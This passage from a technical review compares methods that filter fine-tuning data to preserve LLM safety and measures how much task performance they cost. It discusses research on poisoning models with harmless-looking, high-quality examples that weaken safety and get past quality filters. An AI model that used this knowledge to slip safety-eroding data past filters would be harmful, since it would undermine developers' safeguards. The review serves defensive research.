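It is unclear whether this bias affected the Tulu 3 results, because Reddy and colleagues give an unscaled dot product as the formula for their removal score but also describe a scaled equivalent. An unscaled score could explain why they removed some of the short examples, but not why they removed the longer ones in WildChat.

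Studies also disagree on whether short answers are themselves risky. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked Dolly by answer length alone and trained on five groups of 1,000 examples. They found no consistent relationship between length and ASR, and training on the group with the shortest answers, about three tokens on average, gave an ASR of only 1.8%. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that short answers weaken safety because training on them changes the first tokens of the model's replies. That work includes experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat, so the difference could come from the models.

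The examples a filter tends to flag are not necessarily dangerous. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used Li and colleagues' score to rank the examples in Dolly for Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning on the highest-ranked group gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 84.2%, compared with 1.1% for the lowest-ranked group. For Llama 2 7B Chat, however, the highest-ranked group gave an ASR of 1.3%, while the middle group gave 15.8%. A developer who used the score to filter data for Llama 2 7B Chat would lose the flagged examples and gain little safety.

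### Selecting for quality

Researchers who choose instruction data for quality sometimes keep the kind of example that safety filters remove. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) describes a simple method, which is to fine-tune on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on this set and on two others of the same size, AlpaGasus (high-quality examples selected from Alpaca) and LIMA (examples curated by hand). GPT-4 and PaLM 2, acting as judges, both preferred the model trained on the longest answers.

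Length can't be the only reason for the preference. Language models that act as judges can favour long answers, but the model trained on LIMA wrote answers of similar length and still lost the comparison. The other model seems to have learned something useful from the long examples.

This conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that the Alpaca examples their filter scored highest had answers about 2.5 times as long as the average. A developer who selected the longest answers and then applied this filter would probably remove many of them. Neither paper reports how many examples the two selections share.

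The conflict may not arise with every filter. In six Tulu 3 collections, Reddy and colleagues removed mostly shorter examples, so selecting for long answers would often keep the same examples as their filter. Length is also only a rough guide to quality, because a long answer can be wrong or repetitive, and a short, correct label can be exactly what a classification model needs.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the closest available comparison of quality and risk in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*. They used DataMan, a tool that rates the quality of training text, to score openly harmful examples, ordinary harmless ones, and two groups of harmless-looking examples that weaken safety. The openly harmful examples mostly scored low. The harmless-looking ones overlapped substantially with ordinary data at higher scores, so a quality cutoff strict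 enough to remove them would also remove many ordinary examples.

Li, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 examples that had passed a strict quality selection, and the model gave more harmful responses. Examples can therefore be rated high quality and still be risky. But the overlap shows only that many risky examples are about as good as ordinary ones.

No published study seems to report the correlation between quality scores and risk scores across a whole dataset. That correlation would only partly show whether filters flag useful examples, because a general quality rating does not measure how much an example helps with a particular task. A more direct test is to train one model with the flagged examples removed and another with the same number of random examples removed, then compare how well they do the task.

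## How removing examples lowers task performance, and how the loss is measured

A filter can lower task performance by leaving the model with fewer examples and by removing examples that are more useful than average. Comparing the filtered model with one trained after removing the same number of examples at random measures only the effect of which examples were removed. The effect of having fewer examples is measured by comparing the random-removal model with a third model, trained on the full dataset.

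### Size and selection

Let P_full, P_random and P_filtered be the task scores of the full-data baseline, the random-removal baseline and the filtered model. The loss from filtering then splits into two parts:

P_full − P_filtered = (P_full − P_random) + (P_random − P_filtered).

The first bracket is the size effect, the loss from having fewer examples, regardless of which ones were removed. The second is the selection effect, the further loss that depends on which examples the filter removed. Either effect can be negative, which means it improves performance.

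In their test of SEAL, Shen and colleagues trained all three models on clean data. To fine-tune Llama 2 7B Chat, they started with 49,900 OpenOrca examples and removed 10%. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to the SlimOrca test prompts with the full-data baseline's answers. A model's win rate is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred its answer, so the baseline has a win rate of 50% by definition.

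The win rate was 48.75 after random removal and 49.84 after SEAL. Shrinking the dataset therefore lowered the win rate by 1.25 points, and SEAL's selection recovered 1.09 of them, leaving a loss of 0.16. Shen and colleagues think the loss probably came from the smaller dataset, since the examples were harmless and generally of good quality.

That explanation is plausible, but the differences are too small to confirm it. The SlimOrca win rates in this test are all multiples of 1/640, which suggests about 640 prompts. If so, SEAL fell short of an even score by one prompt and random removal by eight. The standard error of a win rate near 50% on 640 prompts is about 2.0 points, which is larger than either shortfall.

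The two effects are also linked, because P_random appears in both brackets with opposite signs. If the random-removal model happens to score a point too low, the size effect looks a point worse and the selection effect a point better. One unlucky random run could therefore produce an apparent loss from size and a nearly equal gain from selection. Averaging several random runs reduces this problem, and Li and colleagues averaged three.

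SEAL's safety gain on the clean data was also unclear. Its win rate on Anthropic's test of helpful and harmless dialogue was 52.03, compared with 50.16 for random removal. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, random removal did slightly better, with 53.48 to SEAL's 52.58.

### Why fewer examples can mean a worse model

Removing examples gives the model less to learn from and usually shortens training too. Shen and colleagues made two passes over the clean data and updated the model after every 64 examples, which comes to about 1,560 updates on the full dataset but only about 1,400 after removing 10%. The effect they measure for dataset size therefore reflects both fewer examples and fewer updates.

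Researchers can hold the amount of training constant by repeating examples. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes removing safety-related examples from Tulu 3, then repeating randomly chosen remaining examples to restore the dataset to its original size. After a 20% removal, each remaining example would appear 1.25 times as often on average. This repetition can hide a loss that a developer would see after training on the smaller dataset without repeats. It can also make a model memorise its examples, which could lower its score for reasons unrelated to what the filter removed.

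Experiments without a safety filter show that the number of fine-tuning examples can affect task performance. In *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, researchers trained models on samples of different sizes with the same mix of sources. Average performance kept improving as the samples grew, up to the full collection, with large gains on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

The same paper reports results after removing one kind of data at a time. The mathematics examples substantially improved scores on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder mathematics test. Removing examples can therefore mainly weaken the skill they taught, and the loss may not show up on a test of another skill. For instance, if a filter mostly removes answers to open questions, a programming test is unlikely to show the damage.

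Removing an example also discards the harmless parts of its answer. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a method that selects individual tokens rather than whole examples. On a clean dataset, it gave Llama 3 8B better task performance than SEAL or ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's explanation is that the method keeps useful tokens from examples that partly weaken safety.

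### Forced removal of harmless examples

A filter with a fixed removal rate has to remove that share of the data even if little of it is harmful. Suppose a dataset has N examples, a share p of them is openly harmful, and the filter removes a larger share r. It removes rN examples, of which at most pN can be harmful. At least (r − p)N must be harmless, so the harmless share of the removed examples is at least

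(r − p) / r.

This minimum applies even to a filter that finds every harmful example. Three experiments show how much it can vary:

- **Partly contaminated data.** *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) tests a filter called SOT, which favours examples that resemble trusted task data and differ from harmful data. By default, 500 of the 5,000 training examples are harmful and the filter removes 1,000.
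- **Heavily contaminated data.** In REDORCA, the main dataset for SEAL, 22,000 of the 112,000 examples are potentially unsafe. Shen and colleagues removed 20%.
- **Clean data.** In the OpenOrca test above, they removed 10%.

| Dataset | Harmful share (%) | Examples removed | Harmless examples removed, at least | Share of removed examples (%) | Share of all harmless examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
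| SOT mix | 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 11 |
| REDORCA | 19.6 | 22,400 | 400 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenOrca | 0 | 4,990 | 4,990 | 100 | 10 |

The last column matters most for task performance because it gives the share of legitimate training examples lost to filtering. An accurate filter could keep almost all of REDORCA's legitimate examples, but it would have to remove at least one in nine of those in the SOT mix.

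Real filters remove more harmless examples than the minimum. Shen and colleagues printed some of the REDORCA examples that SEAL ranked lowest for Llama 3 8B. One was a helpful reply to someone who wanted to train a dog to attack people, but another only turned the words "European University Association HEADQUARTERS Brussels" into a sentence. The 22,000 examples were also only "potentially" unsafe, so the true minimum is higher if some were harmless.

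Removing a harmless example is not necessarily a mistake, because some of them weaken safety, but the developer still loses whatever it taught.

### When filtering improves task performance

When fine-tuning data is contaminated, a filter can improve task performance by removing examples unrelated to the task. In REDORCA, about 13 of every 64 examples in an update are potentially unsafe, so roughly a fifth of the training goes to material the developer does not want the model to learn.

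Random removal does not change this proportion. After a random 20% removal, REDORCA would have about 72,000 ordinary examples and 17,600 potentially unsafe ones. A perfect filter would leave 89,600 ordinary examples and no unsafe ones. The two datasets are the same size, but the filtered one has 17,600 more examples of the target task. The selection effect on contaminated data therefore mostly measures how well a filter separates harmful examples from ordinary ones, and is a poor measure of the value of the harmless examples the filter removes.

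Shen and colleagues tested three models on REDORCA. The table gives the models' win rates on the SlimOrca test and the resulting effects, where a negative effect is a gain.

| Model | Full data | Random removal | SEAL | Size effect | Selection effect | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50 | 50.80 | 53.88 | −0.80 | −3.08 | −3.88 |
| Merlinite 7B | 50 | 55.00 | 55.78 | −5.00 | −0.78 | −5.78 |
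| Pythia 2.8B | 50 | 41.25 | 49.53 | 8.75 | −8.28 | 0.47 |

SEAL scored higher than random removal on every model, as the explanation predicts, but how much of the gain came from selecting which examples to remove varied by model. For Llama 3 8B, selection accounted for most of the gain. For Merlinite 7B, random removal alone gave 5 of the 5.78 points, so selection added little. Merlinite was already trained to follow instructions, and a shorter run on a contaminated dataset may have done it less damage.

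Only Pythia 2.8B had a large loss. Removing 20% of the examples at random lowered its score by 8.75 points, which is over four standard errors if this test also had about 640 prompts. SEAL avoided nearly all of that loss. Shen and colleagues suggest that losing good examples lowered Pythia's score more because it was a weaker model to begin with. That makes sense, because a weaker model has more to learn from the fine-tuning data. However, they also updated all of Pythia's parameters, while for the other two models they trained only a small set of added ones, so initial skill may not be the only cause of the difference.

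Safety improved along with task performance on the two larger models. On HEx-PHI, SEAL had a win rate of 69.3 for Llama 3 and 61.5 for Merlinite, compared with 56.3 and 50.0 for random removal. For Pythia, SEAL's win rate was slightly lower than random removal's, at 54.5 against 55.5.

An earlier filter, ForgetFilter, gave similar results on contaminated data. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, noticed that a model trained on unsafe examples and then on safe ones forgot the unsafe examples faster than the rest. ForgetFilter fine-tunes a model on the contaminated dataset, trains it further on safe examples, and measures how much worse it has become at reproducing each original answer. It removes the examples the model has forgotten most, then trains a fresh copy of the original model on what remains.

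The tests of ForgetFilter used LLaMA 7B and a dataset of 5,000 examples, half of them unsafe by default. The useful part included SQuAD, in which the model answers questions about a passage. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones.

| Unsafe examples | Full data | After ForgetFilter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 82.4 | 83.1 | +0.7 |
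| Toxic | 76.6 | 77.8 | +1.2 |
| Both | 80.7 | 79.4 | −1.3 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that unsafe examples unrelated to the task interfere with learning it. Their first two results fit this explanation, but the third does not. All three changes are small, and without error ranges or a random-removal baseline, it is hard to tell whether any of them is real.

The test could have detected a large loss, because the model scored only 45.7 before training on the task and improved a great deal with training. But most of what ForgetFilter removed was probably biased or toxic text, which does not teach a model to answer SQuAD questions. The experiment shows that removing such text did little harm to task performance. It does not show what happens when a filter removes good answers.

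ForgetFilter removes every example above a chosen forgetting threshold rather than a fixed share of the dataset, so its design does not impose the minimum of (r − p)/r. But Zhao and colleagues warn that setting the threshold one standard deviation above the average could still misclassify many safe examples when only a small fraction of the dataset is unsafe.

### What can hide or imitate a loss

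Some studies compare a filter only with removing examples at random. Li and colleagues did this for programming, medical questions and mathematics. They concluded that filtering does not reduce task performance and reported that every method scored within 1% of the random baseline, although scores on the programming test differed from it by up to 1.83 points. The random baseline had also lost 20% of its examples, so if the smaller dataset lowered both scores by five points, the comparison would show no loss.

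A test can also miss a loss if the model could do the task before fine-tuning. When the full dataset adds only one point to a model's score, removing a fifth of the examples is unlikely to lower the score much, however good they were. Reporting the score before fine-tuning, as Zhao and colleagues did, lets readers check for this.

Using a judge to compare answers can also misstate the loss. A win rate counts how often the judge prefers an answer, not by how much, so many slight preferences can outweigh a few serious errors. The judge may also respond to style. One of the lowest-ranked harmless examples in REDORCA answers a logic question correctly but calls the user "sweetie". Removing such examples might raise the win rate without making the model better at logic. Conversely, if a filter removes long answers, the model may learn to write shorter ones, and its win rate would fall under a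 judge that favours length, even if the answers were equally correct.

These problems are easier to avoid when a program can check a task's answers. A program can check GSM8K answers, but the SOT experiments used a language model to grade the solutions from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness and clarity. A clear explanation that ends in the wrong number could therefore receive a decent grade. SOT also gives some of the remaining examples more weight during training, so the difference between its score and the score for random removal does not come only from which examples were removed.

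Small tests make the results noisy. HumanEval, a common programming test, has 164 problems, so each problem is worth 0.6 points. For a model that solves a share s of n problems, the standard error is

√(s(1 − s)/n).

With s = 0.53 and n = 164, the standard error is about 3.9 points. For the difference between two models tested on separate sets of problems, it would be about 5.5 points.

Li and colleagues' largest loss on HumanEval was much smaller than that. After training on programming examples, Llama 3 8B scored 53.05% with random removal and 51.22% with He and colleagues' gradient filter. The 1.83-point difference equals three problems.

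Comparing the models problem by problem gives a more precise answer. Both models take the same test, and the problems that both solve or both fail say nothing about which is better. Let b be the number of problems that only the random-removal model solves, and c the number that only the filtered model solves. The difference in scores is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

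Suppose b is 9 and c is 6. The difference is still three problems, but the standard error falls from 5.5 points to about 2.4 because the models agree on the other 149 problems, whose difficulty no longer adds noise.

Even this would not show that the gradient filter had caused a loss. In the most favourable case (b = 3, c = 0), the models would disagree on only three problems, and the random-removal model would solve all three. If two equally good models disagreed on three problems, one or the other would solve all three a quarter of the time. When two models disagree on 10% of problems, a test needs about 1,000 problems for a difference of two percentage points to reach two standard errors.

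Scores also vary between training runs, however large the test is. Reddy and colleagues trained each model with three random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. On GSM8K, Qwen3 1.7B averaged 52.6% after training on all of Tulu 3, with a standard error of 8.2 points, and 58.1% after filtering, with a standard error of 0.4 points. The average was 5.5 points higher after filtering, but one or two poor runs on the full dataset could explain the whole difference. With only one run on each dataset, the filter could have appeared to cause a large gain or a large loss.

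## Measured losses in mathematics, code, classification and general instruction following

Three experiments used several filters to remove 20% of the training examples, then measured task performance. Most scores stayed close to the baseline. The largest losses were in sorting news stories by topic, where accuracy fell by 8 to 13 points, but most of these losses came from DSIR, a general tool for choosing training data rather than a safety filter. In one case, school mathematics scores fell by 10 points after safety filtering, but this was on a small model whose scores varied widely between runs.

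### Code and mathematics with LARF

Li and colleagues tested their filter, LARF, on 10,000 programming examples from Magicoder and 10,000 mathematics examples from MetaMath. They removed the 2,000 examples with the highest risk scores from each set and fine-tuned three models on the rest. For comparison, they also removed 2,000 examples from each set using SEAL, He and colleagues' gradient filter, and random selection, then fine-tuned the models on what remained. They repeated the random removal three times. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved on HumanEval, a programming test, and MATH, a mathematics test.

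| Test | Model | Random removal | LARF | SEAL | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Llama 3 8B | 53.05 | 53.05 | 53.05 | 51.22 |
| HumanEval | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.50 | 62.80 | 62.20 | 64.02 |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5 7B | 71.95 | 72.56 | 71.95 | 73.78 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 21.22 | 21.34 | 21.32 | 21.60 |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.36 | 29.02 | 29.44 | 27.82 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 36.77 | 36.74 | 36.80 | 36.78 |

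LARF stayed within 0.7 points of random removal in every row. The largest differences were for the gradient filter on HumanEval, where it scored 1.8 points lower than random removal on Llama 3 but 1.5 and 1.8 points higher on the other two models. These differences are probably noise, since each amounts to about three problems and the direction varies by model.

With no full-data baseline, these results cover only the selection effect. Li and colleagues also left out the models' scores before fine-tuning.

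The models seem to have learned little from the examples. Li and colleagues trained them with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small number of added parameters. They added these parameters to only two weight matrices in each layer, which for Llama 3 8B comes to about 3.4 million parameters, or 0.04% of the model. In their safety experiments, they had added them to all the linear layers.

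The four MATH scores for Qwen2.5 are also close, differing by at most 0.06 points, or three problems out of 5,000. If two equally good models disagreed on 2% of the problems, chance alone would typically separate their scores by about ten problems. The four versions of Qwen2.5 therefore probably gave nearly the same answers, whichever examples they had trained on. A test like this could not detect a loss from filtering even if the removed examples had been excellent.

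### Tulu 3 with repeated runs

Reddy and colleagues made the most careful measurements of the three, because they had a full-data baseline and trained every model three times. They compared five versions of Tulu 3: the full collection and four versions with 20% of the examples removed, either at random, by the content grader, by He and colleagues' gradient filter, or by their own filter. They call the last version SafeTulu. Their training was also much heavier than in the LARF experiment, with 2,297 steps of up to 262,000 tokens each.

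The table shows how many percentage points the average score on SafeTulu was above or below the full-data baseline. MBPP consists of short Python problems, MMLU Pro of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and IFEval of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Test | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +5.5 | −0.8 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
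| MATH 500 | +6.4 | +0.4 | −0.8 | +1.7 |
| MBPP | +2.4 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| MMLU Pro | +2.6 | +0.5 | −0.8 | +2.3 |
| IFEval | +8.9 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

Seven of the 20 scores fell, none by more than a point. Qwen3's large gains are due more to its baseline than to the filter. Its full-data IFEval score was 37.2%, with a standard error of 7.4 points, which is consistent with two runs near 45% and one near 22%. SafeTulu's IFEval gain over random removal was only 0.9 points.

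Random removal also lowered scores only slightly, by an average of 0.2 points across the five tests on the other three models. The missing full-data baseline in the LARF experiment may therefore hide only a small loss, although losing a fifth of 10,000 examples could matter more than losing a fifth of a collection 94 times as large. Reddy and colleagues also list a single training length. If they used it for all five versions, the models with less data repeated some examples, which could have hidden part of the effect of having less data.

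The one large loss came from He and colleagues' filter on Llama 3.2 1B. The model's GSM8K score fell from 33.4% with the full data to 23.5% with the filtered data. It scored 31.9% after random removal and 32.6% with SafeTulu. By these averages, 1.5 points of the loss came from the smaller dataset and 8.4 from which examples the filter removed.

But the filtered score has a standard error of 4.9 points, so the three runs differed widely. With three runs, none can be more than two standard errors from their average, so the best scored at most about 33.3%, roughly the same as the full-data baseline. A t-test, which accounts for the small number of runs, gives a probability of about 18% for a gap this large if the filter had no effect. The experiment also included dozens of other comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a large gap by chance.

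Runs can also go badly without a safety filter. After random removal, Olmo 2 1B averaged 8.5% on MBPP, down from 12.7%, with a standard error of 4.3 points. Two ordinary runs and one that solved almost nothing would give that average and standard error. Something similar may have happened to Llama 3.2 1B, whose scores on the other four tests fell by 1.3 points or less with the same filter.

### Contaminated data and DSIR

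*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* introduced the SOT filter and tested SOT and other filters on training sets of 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful. Each filter removed 1,000 examples. The tasks included AGNews, in which a model sorts news stories into four topics, and two sets of mathematics problems, MetaMathQA and GSM8K. Each task had 1,000 test examples. The researchers measured accuracy on AGNews and had a language model rate the answers to the other tasks from 1 to 5.

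They compared SOT with several other methods, including DSIR. DSIR estimates how common words and short phrases are in two sets of text, the training data and a trusted set, and gives each example z the weight

weight(z) = p_trusted(z) / p_train(z).

DSIR gives an example a high weight if its wording is more typical of the trusted set than of the training data. It doesn't measure safety, but the researchers steered it towards safe data by using 50 safe examples from the task as the trusted set. Conversations about crime or abuse share little wording with news stories or mathematics problems, so they should get low weights.

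The table lists every loss of more than 7 points of accuracy, or more than 0.4 points on the rating scale, that the SOT researchers and Reddy and colleagues measured in mathematics, code, classification and general tasks.

| Test | Model | Filter | Full data | Random removal | Filtered | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (%) | Gemma 3 4B | DSIR | 89.9 | 89.8 | 76.5 | 13.3 |
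| AGNews (%) | Llama 3 8B | DSIR | 86.2 | 86.1 | 73.0 | 13.1 |
| AGNews (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | DSIR | 87.6 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 10.7 |
| AGNews (%) | Qwen3 8B | DSIR | 90.4 | 90.2 | 82.7 | 7.5 |
| AGNews (%) | Gemma 3 4B | SOT | 89.9 | 89.8 | 81.8 | 8.0 |
| GSM8K (%) | Llama 3.2 1B | Gradient filter | 33.4 | 31.9 | 23.5 | 8.4 |
| GSM8K (1–5) | Qwen3 8B | DSIR | 3.890 | 3.912 | 3.115 | 0.797 |
| MetaMathQA (1–5) | Qwen3 8B | DSIR | 3.614 | 3.456 | 3.017 | 0.439 |
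| MetaMathQA (1–5) | Qwen3 8B | SEAL | 3.614 | 3.456 | 3.018 | 0.438 |

Random removal accounts for at most 1.5 points of the accuracy losses, so nearly all of each loss depends on which examples the filter removed. On MetaMathQA, random removal accounts for about a quarter of the fall in ratings.

The losses in the SOT experiments are too large to blame on the choice of test questions. DSIR's four AGNews losses are between five and eight standard errors. The three losses in rating are between 0.6 and 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, where the standard error of the difference between two averages of 1,000 ratings can't exceed 0.09. But the researchers don't report error ranges across repeated training runs, so any single loss could still come from a bad run. Chance is much less likely to explain DSIR's results on AGNews, because accuracy fell on all four models.

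SEAL's loss on MetaMathQA happened only with Qwen3. On the other three models, SEAL scored slightly higher than the full-data baseline. With Qwen3, SEAL also greatly reduced harmful answers after training on MetaMathQA, but not noticeably after training on the other three datasets in this comparison. Perhaps SEAL selected very different examples in that case, or perhaps the run was unusual. On the same test, SOT scored 3.472, close to random removal.

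In mathematics, DSIR lowered Qwen3's GSM8K rating by 0.78 points but raised Gemma's by 0.89, from 3.752 to 4.637. These were the largest loss and gain in rating for any filter in the comparison.

SOT improved on the full-data rating in 10 of 12 tests on SlimOrca, MetaMathQA and GSM8K, and both exceptions were on Qwen3. Part of the gain came from weighting the remaining examples during training. On SlimOrca, Llama 3.1 scored 3.764 with the full data, 3.834 when SOT only removed examples, and 3.895 when it also weighted the rest.

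### Why classification lost most

Random removal lowered accuracy at sorting news stories by only 0.1 to 1.2 points, so the task doesn't need all the data. DSIR also reduced harmful answers substantially, which suggests that it removed many of the harmful examples and so left more news stories than random removal did. Yet DSIR lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points more than random removal.

One possible reason is that 50 trusted examples cover the task poorly. A random sample of 50 stories would usually include between 6 and 19 on each of the four topics, and only a small part of each topic's vocabulary. DSIR favours stories that share words with the sample, so the model may see too few stories about people, companies and events that the sample doesn't mention. The researchers did not report which stories DSIR removed, so this explanation is untested.

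DSIR may also have left less text to learn from. Fine-tuning on SlimOrca took 17.5 minutes after DSIR, compared with 34 minutes after random removal and after each of the other filters the researchers timed. They say every selection method kept 80% of the examples. If so, the examples DSIR kept from SlimOrca must have been much shorter.

The short labels could also contribute to the loss. A classification model has to learn to tell the topics apart and to answer with only the label. If filtering makes it less likely to answer with only the label, it might describe the right topic in a sentence and still be marked wrong. But the SOT results don't separate wrong topics from badly formatted answers, and other filters did much less damage to the same task. The loss was between 0.3 and 3.9 points with SEAL, and between 0.2 and 1.5 with SAFT, which flags examples with unusual hidden states.

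Some filters might remove classification examples more often than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) scored examples by the size of their gradients, without comparing them with harmful answers. They found that examples with large gradients damaged safety the most, and described these as format mismatches, in which the dataset gives a label or a very short answer where the model would have written more. A filter that removes large gradients would therefore tend to remove classification examples. Filters based on compliance tend to keep them, since Zhang and colleagues found that classification was common among their lowest-risk examples.

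Bach and colleagues removed about 80% of each batch. In one comparison, they trained three models on four tasks in sequence, using either the examples with the smallest gradients or those with gradients closest to the median. Training on the smallest-gradient examples was better for safety but gave lower average task scores: 60.1 against 60.9 for Qwen2.5 7B, 44.5 against 46.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 56.3 against 58.1 for Qwen3 4B. A small gradient often means the model already gives nearly the wanted answer, so it has little left to learn from the example. The averages don't show whether classification suffered more than other tasks.

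The scoring methods may also explain why classification stands out. AGNews was the only one of these SOT tasks scored simply as right or wrong. The judge's ratings can partly hide wrong answers, so the same loss of skill could look smaller in mathematics.

### Multi-step reasoning

There are good reasons to expect losses in mathematics. LARF's highest-risk MetaMath examples had much longer solutions than average, and Zhang and colleagues name tasks with long, multi-step reasoning as a challenge to making training data both safe and useful. But they reported only attack success rates after filtering, not task scores, so their experiments don't establish whether removing such examples reduces performance.

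There is limited evidence that safety filters reduce task performance by removing useful examples. Removing LARF's highest-risk examples did not lower MATH scores by more than 0.03 points compared with random removal, but this is weak evidence because the training was light. MetaMath also contains many rewritten versions of the same problems, so the model may have learned the same methods from the versions that remained.

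Mathematics scores also held up on SafeTulu, which is a stronger test because it involved heavier training and repeated runs. One likely reason is that the filter removed little from some of the mathematics collections. It removed only 7.9% of NuminaMath, so that source made up a larger share of SafeTulu than of the full collection. The result shows that this filter preserved mathematical skill on Tulu 3, but it doesn't show what would happen with a filter that removed more worked solutions.

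The fall in GSM8K accuracy with He and colleagues' filter might have come from removing useful mathematics examples. The filter had often selected calculations in Alpaca, and it may have removed many of the mathematics examples in Tulu 3 as well, but Reddy and colleagues do not report how many examples it removed from each collection. If the removed examples were essential for GSM8K, the other models should have lost accuracy too, but Olmo 2 1B fell by only 0.8 points and Llama 3.1 8B by 0.5. Qwen3 1.7B scored 2.5 points higher than after random removal.

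Removing a fifth of the examples can improve performance if the filter selects for quality. The SOT paper also tests the method behind AlpaGasus, which removes examples that a language model grades poorly. On MetaMathQA, this method raised the rating above the full-data baseline on all four models, by between 0.06 and 0.57 points. But a language model graded both the training examples and the final answers, so some of the gain may reflect a style that such judges prefer.

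All of these tests use fairly short solutions, and Reddy and colleagues trained on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens. Developers now train models to reason at much greater length, and none of these experiments measured how filtering out long solutions affects that ability.

### Small models

Pythia 2.8B's large loss after random removal suggested that weaker models depend more on their fine-tuning data. The GSM8K loss on Llama 3.2 1B fits this idea. On Llama 3.1 8B, neither gradient filter lowered any of the five scores in the SafeTulu experiment by more than a point.

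Other small models do not fit the pattern. Olmo 2 1B lost at most 0.8 points with either gradient filter, and Qwen3 1.7B showed no loss. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model in the SOT experiments, lost 8.1 points on AGNews with SOT, while the larger models lost at most 1.7. But SOT also gave Gemma its biggest gains in mathematics, about 0.5 points on both MetaMathQA and GSM8K. The models also differ in their original training, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of size.

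There is also little evidence for models larger than 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues applied LARF to models with 32, 70 and 72 billion parameters, but reported only the safety results.

### General instruction following

Scores for general tasks changed less than those for classification or mathematics. In the SOT experiments, the safety filters SEAL, SAFT and SOT raised or lowered the SlimOrca rating by at most 0.13 points. SafeTulu lost at most 0.8 points on IFEval.

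An earlier study of SAFT also found almost no change. In *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Choi, Du and Li (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 3,000 questions and answers from the BeaverTails dataset, of which 10% to 30% were harmful. Their filter finds the directions in which the model's hidden states vary most across the dataset, and removes examples that lie beyond a threshold along those directions. They used BLEURT, a measure of similarity in meaning, to compare the model's answers to harmless questions with the reference answers.

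The average BLEURT score was between 0.504 and 0.508 with the full data and between 0.498 and 0.526 after filtering. But the score hardly changed with the training data. When 30% of the examples were harmful, removing all of them by label raised it only from 0.504 to 0.509. Choi and colleagues concluded that their filter did not reduce helpfulness, but a real loss might not have shown up in this score.

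General tests can also miss the skills that filters are most likely to affect. Many of the high-risk Dolly examples that Zhang and colleagues found were brainstorming and open questions, but neither IFEval nor MMLU Pro measures how well a model develops ideas or writes a long answer. The filter that produced SafeTulu removed almost a third of the human-written answers in No Robots, and none of Reddy and colleagues' task tests measures the quality of such writing.

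## Safety gained and performance lost as more data is removed

Removing the riskiest 20% of examples from clean data has lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by as much as 42.5 points, but has sometimes not lowered it at all. Removing more does not always help. When Reddy and colleagues filtered Tulu 3 at several removal rates, the ASR fell until 20% of the data was gone, but at 40% it was back near its starting value. They did not report task performance at each rate, so their results can't show which rate gives the best trade-off.

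### What removing 20% achieves

Zhang and colleagues removed the riskiest 2,000 of 10,000 examples from Alpaca and from Dolly, using several filters, and fine-tuned three models on the rest. The table gives the ASR in percent on DirectHarm4. The last column is the share of the damage that their own filter, DataShield, prevented:

(ASR with full data − ASR after filtering) / (ASR with full data − ASR before fine-tuning).

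| Model | Dataset | Before fine-tuning | Full data | SEAL | LARF | DataShield | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 12.75 | 23.75 | 16.25 | 15.00 | 14.25 | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 12.75 | 79.00 | 66.75 | 62.50 | 60.00 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 11.00 | 61.75 | 42.50 | 39.50 | 32.50 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 11.00 | 80.50 | 53.75 | 50.25 | 47.00 | 48% |
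| Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca | 9.50 | 61.75 | 43.75 | 34.75 | 26.75 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Dolly | 9.50 | 78.50 | 55.25 | 52.25 | 51.25 | 39% |

The largest fall in ASR on this test was 35 points, for Qwen2.5 on Alpaca. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, DataShield lowered the ASR of Llama 3.1 on Dolly by 42.5 points, from 80.0% to 37.5%. On DirectHarm4, it lowered the ASR of Llama 3 on Dolly by only 19 points, leaving it almost five times as high as before fine-tuning. For every model, DataShield prevented a smaller share of the damage on Dolly than on Alpaca. Perhaps more of Dolly's examples weaken safety, so the 8,000 left after filtering can still do most of the damage.

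Some of these gains may come simply from training on less data, because Zhang and colleagues did not include a version with 20% removed at random. In their other experiments, fine-tuning on 1,000 random Dolly examples gave ASRs of 21.5% to 37.0%, compared with 78.5% to 80.5% for the full 10,000. For Alpaca, the smaller random set also gave a much lower ASR on two models, but a higher one on Llama 3. A random 20% cut would presumably have a much smaller effect than these 90% cuts.

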